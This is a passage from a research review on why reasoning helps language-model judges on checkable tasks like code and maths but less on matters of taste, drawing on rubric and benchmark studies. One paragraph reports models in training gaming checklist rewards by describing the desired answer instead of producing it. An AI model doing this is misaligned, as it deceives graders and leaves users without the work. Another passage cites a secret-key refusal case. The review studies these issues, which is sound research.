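| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 92.1 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 95.0 |

The combined plan raised accuracy by 32.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 27.5 for QwQ-32B, compared with 17.5 and 11.1 points for their ordinary counterparts, so the reasoning models nearly caught up. Reasoning had therefore hurt these judges mainly because they applied it to the wrong criteria. However, scores under the plan were so close to 100% that they left little room for a gain from reasoning to appear.

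On LLMBar, which leaves more room for improvement, the combined plan raised DeepSeek-V3 from 76.5% to 86.8% and DeepSeek-R1 from 79.0% to 86.2%, so the reasoning model lost its small lead. QwQ-32B's lead over Qwen2.5-32B shrank from 11.6 points to 7.5. On this test, good criteria seem to replace some of what reasoning provides, much as a reference answer does in mathematics.

The plans that judges wrote for themselves helped less. They only brought the reasoning models back to about the level of ordinary judges without a plan, and they lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy. In *RubricBench*, too, human criteria worked much better than the judge's own. On RewardBench, the combined plan added 0.4 to 3.4 points. BiasBench and LLMBar test whether a judge can avoid being misled by superficial appeal, so PlanJudge may not help when the choice between two good answers is only a matter of taste.

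### Misjudged criteria and misleading totals

One objection to rubrics is that a judge can misapply a criterion. In the patient example, a mistake about one essential criterion would change a reply's score by 1.0/3.9, or 26 points out of 100. Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. Judges accepted responses that only partly met a criterion, or they added requirements it did not contain. In one case, an assistant correctly refused to reveal a secret key but mentioned the confidential rule behind its refusal. The judge decided that the response met a criterion against revealing such rules, apparently because the refusal itself was right.

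Asking about one criterion at a time reduces these errors. In *RubricEval*, judges that wrote a justification were 7 to 12 points more accurate when they checked criteria separately than when they checked the whole list at once. On the coding records in RuVerBench, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested was less accurate when it checked four or five criteria together. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge also helped, but this can only correct mistakes that vary between attempts. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so repeating the question would rarely change its answer.

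Simple yes-or-no criteria also lose detail. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B grade students' science answers using either two categories or five. Accuracy was 76% with two categories and 57% with five. Part of this drop is unavoidable because guesses are less likely to be right with more categories, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. A rubric designer must therefore choose between criteria that a judge can apply reliably and criteria that distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

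A more basic objection is that the total may not match anyone's preference, even if every verdict is correct. The two replies to the patient have the same score, but a doctor would probably prefer reply B because it includes warning signs, while an anxious patient might prefer reply A. Cao and colleagues found in *JudgeProfile* that learning the weights from labelled examples helps. But one set of weights can't suit both the doctor and the patient, and some preferences may be impossible to put into words.

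Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score, instead of adding up the criteria. Removing the importance labels did no harm, with a HealthBench score of 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Covering enough of what makes a good answer seems to have mattered more than weighting each criterion precisely.

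A model in training can also exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, models learned to satisfy a checklist by describing the response that the user wanted instead of writing it. The researchers fixed this by adding a criterion to every checklist that the response should address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit its context. Deciding whether a response meets that criterion is close to making an overall judgment again.

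## Tasks that are partly checkable, where the explanations predict different results

A rubric separates the qualities a judge can check from those that are matters of taste. Separating them is also a good way to test the four explanations, which predict similar results for sums and poems but different results for many tasks in between.

A sum has a known answer, a judge can work it out, RLVR has given the judge practice at similar problems, and people agree about the result. A poem usually has none of these properties. A large reasoning gain on sums and a small one on poems therefore fits all four accounts. A better test is a task with only some of these properties. For example, the year a minor treaty came into force is known and undisputed, but thinking for longer won't produce it.

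### What each account predicts

The table shows the reasoning gain each explanation predicts for a judge without a reference answer, followed by the results so far. Code review and writing each have two rows, one for what a judge can check and one for matters of taste.

| Case | Solving | Transfer | Agreement-ceiling | Benchmark | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | Small | Small, unless training rewarded recall | Large | Large | Small, sometimes a loss |
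| Code review: does it work? | Large | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Code review: style | None | None without practice | Small, because people disagree | Clear, given enough items | No consistent lead for reasoning models |
| Writing: countable limits | Large | Large if training rewarded such limits | Large | Large | Large lead for one reasoning model |
| Writing: quality | None | None without practice | Grows with agreement | Clear, given enough items | A few points at most |
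| Long reports: single facts | Small | Small | Large | Large | Not measured separately |
| Proofs: elegance | None | None without practice | Large where people agree | Clear, given enough items | Not measured |

Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped judges little on knowledge questions, which test recall. The solving and transfer accounts can both explain this result, but disagreement and a shortage of items cannot, because nobody disputes the answers and such questions make up half of JudgeBench. To tell the solving and transfer accounts apart, researchers could train a judge with RLVR on recall questions alone. The transfer account predicts that a reasoning gain would then appear, while the solving account predicts that the gain would stay small because there is still little to work out.

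### Code that works and code that developers like

In *CodeJudgeBench*, tests determine which answer is better, and reasoning judges beat ordinary ones by a wide margin. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* also uses code, but its labels are developers' choices, and the advantage mostly disappears. On code edits, four reasoning models matched the developers 52–54% of the time, and so did two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In coding conversations, the reasoning models scored 62–66% and the ordinary ones 64–67%. The reasoning models did somewhat better only on code completions, with 58–66% against 54–62%.

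These figures leave out verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. If those verdicts count as mistakes, GPT-5 beats GPT-4o by 16 points on completions, 6 on edits and 3 on conversations. On edits and conversations, GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o, but its consistent verdicts were no closer to what developers wanted. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so this is only weak evidence about what reasoning does.

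Disagreement among developers accounts for part of the low scores. When several annotators reviewed the same choices, the majority agreed with the original developer on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of conversations. But this check covered only 30 examples of each kind, so each figure could easily be off by 15 points.

When judging completions, the models gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. The paper suggests that judges favour properties they can verify from the code alone, while clarity may depend on a team's habits. In one example, a developer preferred the edit with more comments and less error handling, but the judge preferred the other. If judges work this way, longer reasoning could make them better at deciding whether code works without making them agree with developers more often.

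Even the checkable part of code review requires judgment about how much suspicion is enough to reject a design. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, and they differed mainly in how often they rejected correct ones, which ranged from 2% to 59%.

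Other studies confirm that AI judges do worse on style than on behaviour, though they didn't compare judges with and without reasoning. He et al. found that three frontier models agreed with people about code readability significantly less than one person agreed with the others. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), an ordinary Llama judge assessed 100 code review comments. Its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.85 on whether a comment was relevant but 0.64 on whether it was clear.

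*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) complicates the split between behaviour and style. It tested reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs, using five criteria: correctness, running time, memory use, readability and security. The models were of limited use on anything except correctness. A computer can measure running time and memory use, so the weak results can't all be due to criteria that are matters of taste. The transfer account can explain them, because training on code mostly rewards correct output, though tests with time limits also reward some speed. It would be worth checking whether reasoning helps a judge pick the faster of two correct programs, because a judge can often work that out and people have no reason to disagree about it.

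### Countable limits and long reports

The request for a goldfish poem might also ask for exactly eight lines and no use of the word "water". A judge can check both requirements by counting the lines and searching for the word, but must still decide which poem is better. In Pan and colleagues' test of single criteria, a reasoning model did much better than an ordinary one on requirements like these but no better on style and tone.

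This contrast fits both the solving account and the transfer account. Spangher and colleagues note that RLVR often includes checks on format and length, so a judge may have been trained on this kind of counting.

People probably agree more about line counts than about tone, although there is little direct evidence. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people and language models sort written reasons for judgments of literary style. Three language models agreed most on whether a reason mentioned a formal constraint (kappa of 0.70) and least on whether it mentioned fit with the genre (0.40), and human coders showed the same general pattern. These scores measure agreement about what the reasons mention, which is easier to reach than agreement about whether a passage meets the constraint or suits the genre.

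Long factual reports are less checkable than they look. Each claim is true or false, but a judge usually has to look it up, and reasoning without a source adds little. Spangher and colleagues wrote programs to check press releases, but the programs could compare stated revenue or earnings with the company's official filings in only 0.6% of releases and test the internal arithmetic in only 0.1%. None of their factual checks predicted which releases journalists would pick up.

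Reasoning should help a judge more with contradictions within a report than with isolated factual errors, because the judge can spot a contradiction without an outside source. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on long outputs, including research reports, but they did not separate contradictions from facts that need looking up. Researchers could test the solving account by planting both kinds of error in the same reports. The account predicts that reasoning would help with the contradictions but barely help with the isolated factual errors.

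### Proofs that are all correct

Correct proofs of the same statement can differ a great deal in quality. Comparing them is a useful case because reasoning usually helps judges most in mathematics, but here there is no mistake for the judge to find.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) uses 218 pairs of proofs collected from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in the programming language Lean. Lean checks that a proof is valid, and human reviewers then decide whether it is good enough for the library. Each pair contains a version that reviewers sent back and the revision they accepted. Six judges scored each version separately on five qualities, such as structure and good use of existing results, and could search the library first. They gave the accepted version the higher score in 63.5–80.8% of pairs.

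Some of this is more checkable than it sounds. In one case, the first version included a long proof of a result already in Mathlib, and the revision replaced it with a single line. The judge searched the library, found the result and marked the first version down. The verdicts were also noisy, since repeating a judge's run changed between a fifth and nearly half of them.

The agreement-ceiling account makes a distinctive prediction about the elegance of proofs, because people often agree about it. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), three of the paper's authors and one outside expert compared correct solutions to competition problems. The table shows how often two people agreed, counting cases where only one had a preference as half an agreement.

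| Quality | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Insight | 85.1% |
| Little heavy calculation | 84.8% |
| Elegance | 83.0% |
| Easy to follow | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% |

Of the five qualities, people agreed least about conciseness, though it sounds like the easiest to measure. The annotators explained that solutions were wordy in different ways, so their judgments depended on which unnecessary passages they noticed. Petrov and colleagues replaced these impressions with a calculation. A model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the argument, and wordiness is the original length divided by the new length. We therefore can't infer from how much people agree about a quality whether anyone knows how to measure it.

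The figure for elegance is uncertain. The authors agreed with one another 89.0% of the time, but the outside expert, who judged 22 pairs, agreed with them only 72.7% of the time.

Larger studies of mathematicians also mostly find agreement. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) compared British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates, and found that the three groups broadly agreed. *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians about how well several proofs explained the same result. But Matthew Inglis, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that he would have expected such judgments to be unstable, because mathematicians in his own research had disagreed about the quality of proofs.

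According to Sa's doctoral thesis, mathematicians generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them beautiful. It might therefore be harder to write a rubric for elegance than to collect reliable labels.

If disagreement hides the reasoning gain on matters of taste, reasoning should produce a clear gain when judges compare proofs for elegance. If reasoning helps judges by letting them solve the problem, it should produce no gain here, because both proofs already reach the right result. Caldwell's pairs would be a convenient place to start, but there are too few to detect a small gain. If reasoning changed a quarter of the verdicts, the gain would have to reach about seven points to be distinguishable from chance.

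### What programs and written criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues provide the broadest survey of which preferences are checkable. Their 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts cover 42 tasks in seven fields: mathematics, code, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

They predicted people's choices with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria, and with a full model (Llama 3.1 8B) trained directly on the texts and choices. A language model scored each text on the criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". The table gives the AUC for ranking preferred texts above the others. Since 0.5 is guessing, the share of predictable preference that programs and criteria miss is

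1 − (AUC with criteria − 0.5)/(AUC of the full model − 0.5)

| Task | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes that moderators removed | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 4% |
| Accepted answers, mathematics | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |
| Votes on answers, mathematics | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Code that maintainers merged | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
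| Votes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |

The shares for mathematics, 8% to 26%, cover only the predictable part of people's preferences. The full model scores only 0.644 and 0.688 on the two tasks at either end of that range, so most of what decides whether someone accepts an answer or votes for it remains unexplained.

Several attempts to close the gaps did not succeed. Raising the number of criteria for short stories from 8 to 144 increased the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend suggested a limit of about 0.668. Better prompts and other ways of combining the criteria made little difference. Two people then read texts that scored well with the full model but not on the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, which are hard to turn into rules even though they are easy to name.

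Despite their name, the programs mostly measure surface properties such as length and structure, which account for 918 of the 940 features behind the main results. Only 17 features test whether something works, and all 17 belong to the task about merged code. In mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. A high score for programs therefore doesn't mean that a task can be checked the way arithmetic can, or that reasoning would help a judge.

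The study also does not directly measure the reasoning gain, because Spangher and colleagues excluded reasoning models as judges. Their judges answered each criterion with a single token, which the reasoning models' format did not allow. A reasoning judge might apply the criteria better and close some of the gap. The gap is large on short stories, where five ordinary judges gave AUCs of 0.619 to 0.660 with the same criteria, compared with 0.792 for the full model.

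The results still count against a simple version of the agreement-ceiling account. On short stories, readers evidently share preferences that criteria-based judges miss, so disagreement among readers is not what limits those judges. The results also suggest a difficulty that none of the four accounts mentions. A reasoning judge has to put its analysis into words, and a model may learn a preference that is hard to describe more easily from examples than through reasoning. This could help explain why the judges in *LitBench* did worse when they wrote explanations first, though nobody has tested it.

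### Judging a computer-use agent step by step

*OSWorld-Pro* asks judges four questions about each step that an agent takes on a computer: which subgoal the step aims at, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal. Three sizes of GPT-5.6 judged the same records at six levels of reasoning. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" verdicts, with no reasoning and then with the most reasoning. The second column gives the agreement (kappa) between two people working independently.

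| Question | Kappa between people | One person's score | Sol (large) | Terra (medium) | Luna (small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 94.5 → 97.0 | 93.3 → 97.6 | 90.4 → 97.7 |
| Completed? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 67.8 → 94.3 | 82.8 → 94.8 | 81.2 → 93.3 |
| Progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 69.5 → 74.7 | 67.6 → 69.2 | 53.6 → 52.8 |
| Feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 67.5 → 61.9 | 65.2 → 62.0 | 58.9 → 58.9 |

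Reasoning helped on the two questions where people agreed most. On the other two, feasibility and progress, it helped little or did harm, and judges still performed far worse than people. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that these two questions are more subjective. A subgoal can look impossible until someone opens the right menu, and people could disagree about whether a step that adds both a feature and a bug counts as progress.

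Disagreement is too slight to explain this result, though the agreement-ceiling account seems at first to predict it. A kappa of 0.847 is still very high, and a person scores 91.6 on feasibility, while the best reasoning judge scores about 67. So little disagreement could hide only a small part of a gain, and it could not turn a gain into a loss.

The loss came from Sol marking fewer cases as infeasible when it reasoned for longer. It marked 9.7% as infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, while people marked 15.3%. The solving account can partly explain this, since the screenshots may not show whether an option exists, and the judge can't work it out. Under the transfer account, RLVR training could also contribute, because nearly all its problems have a solution, so it rewards a model for continuing to look for one and rarely for concluding that there is none. That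 is a guess, but researchers could test it by including impossible problems in the training.

The comparison is limited because all three judges come from one model family. Also, *OSWorld-Pro* scores feasibility only on steps where the judge identified the right subgoal, so the scored steps differ slightly between levels of reasoning.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

In these studies, the questions, answers or judges usually change along with the label. A better experiment would keep all three the same and collect two labels for each answer.

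Researchers would start with questions that have known answers and have several models answer each one, with an explanation. Several experts would mark every answer as right or wrong. Separately, 21 people would compare each pair of answers and say which they preferred. The judge would then have to pick the right answer from pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and the answer most people preferred from pairs where both are right. The judge would be a hybrid model, so it could do both tasks with reasoning on and off. It would also do them with and without the reference answer, which should contain only the final result so that it reveals nothing about style.

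| Account | Gain in picking the right answer, no reference | The same, with a reference | Gain in picking the preferred answer when both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | Large | Almost none | None |
| Transfer | Large in subjects that RLVR covered | Small, as little room remains | None at first, but a gain after practice on such pairs |
| Agreement-ceiling | Large | Small, as little room remains | Small against one person's choice, large against the majority's |
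| Benchmark | Large | Small, as little room remains | Clear even against one person's choice, given enough pairs |

The last column is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. Suppose reasoning truly adds 12 points to a judge's accuracy on both tasks, and that 75% of people prefer the same answer in each pair. If the judge's verdicts were scored against one person's choice, the measured gain on preferences would be 6 points. A majority of 21 people would pick the more popular answer about 99% of the time, so scoring the same verdicts against that majority would give a gain of almost 12 points. If the gain stayed near zero even against the majority, disagreement between people could not be the reason.

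The reference answer also helps show whether a gain on preferences comes from checking the answers. When both answers are right, the final result should not help the judge predict which one people prefer. If the gain shrinks when the judge is given the reference, the judge was probably using its reasoning to check the answers.

The solving and transfer accounts predict the same result for an untrained judge, so the experiment needs a second copy of the judge, trained in both modes on preferences between correct answers. A reasoning gain that appeared only after this training would support the transfer account.

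Jayarao and colleagues have run part of this design. They gave quick judges reference answers, rubrics and worked examples, and report that these judges still did significantly worse than reasoning judges. That seems to conflict with *S2J*, where supplying a correct answer removed the reasoning judge's lead. But many RewardBench items, such as those on chat and safety, have no single correct answer to supply, and they describe giving references only to the quick judges.

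The experiment would be affordable. If reasoning changes a quarter of the verdicts, detecting a three-point gain takes about 1,100 pairs. With 21 people judging each pair, that is roughly 23,000 comparisons, fewer than the 40,000 or so in MultiPref. The result would probably be mixed but still useful. If reasoning added 12 points on correctness and 3 points on preferences scored against the majority's choice, disagreement among people could explain little of the 9-point difference, which would need another explanation.
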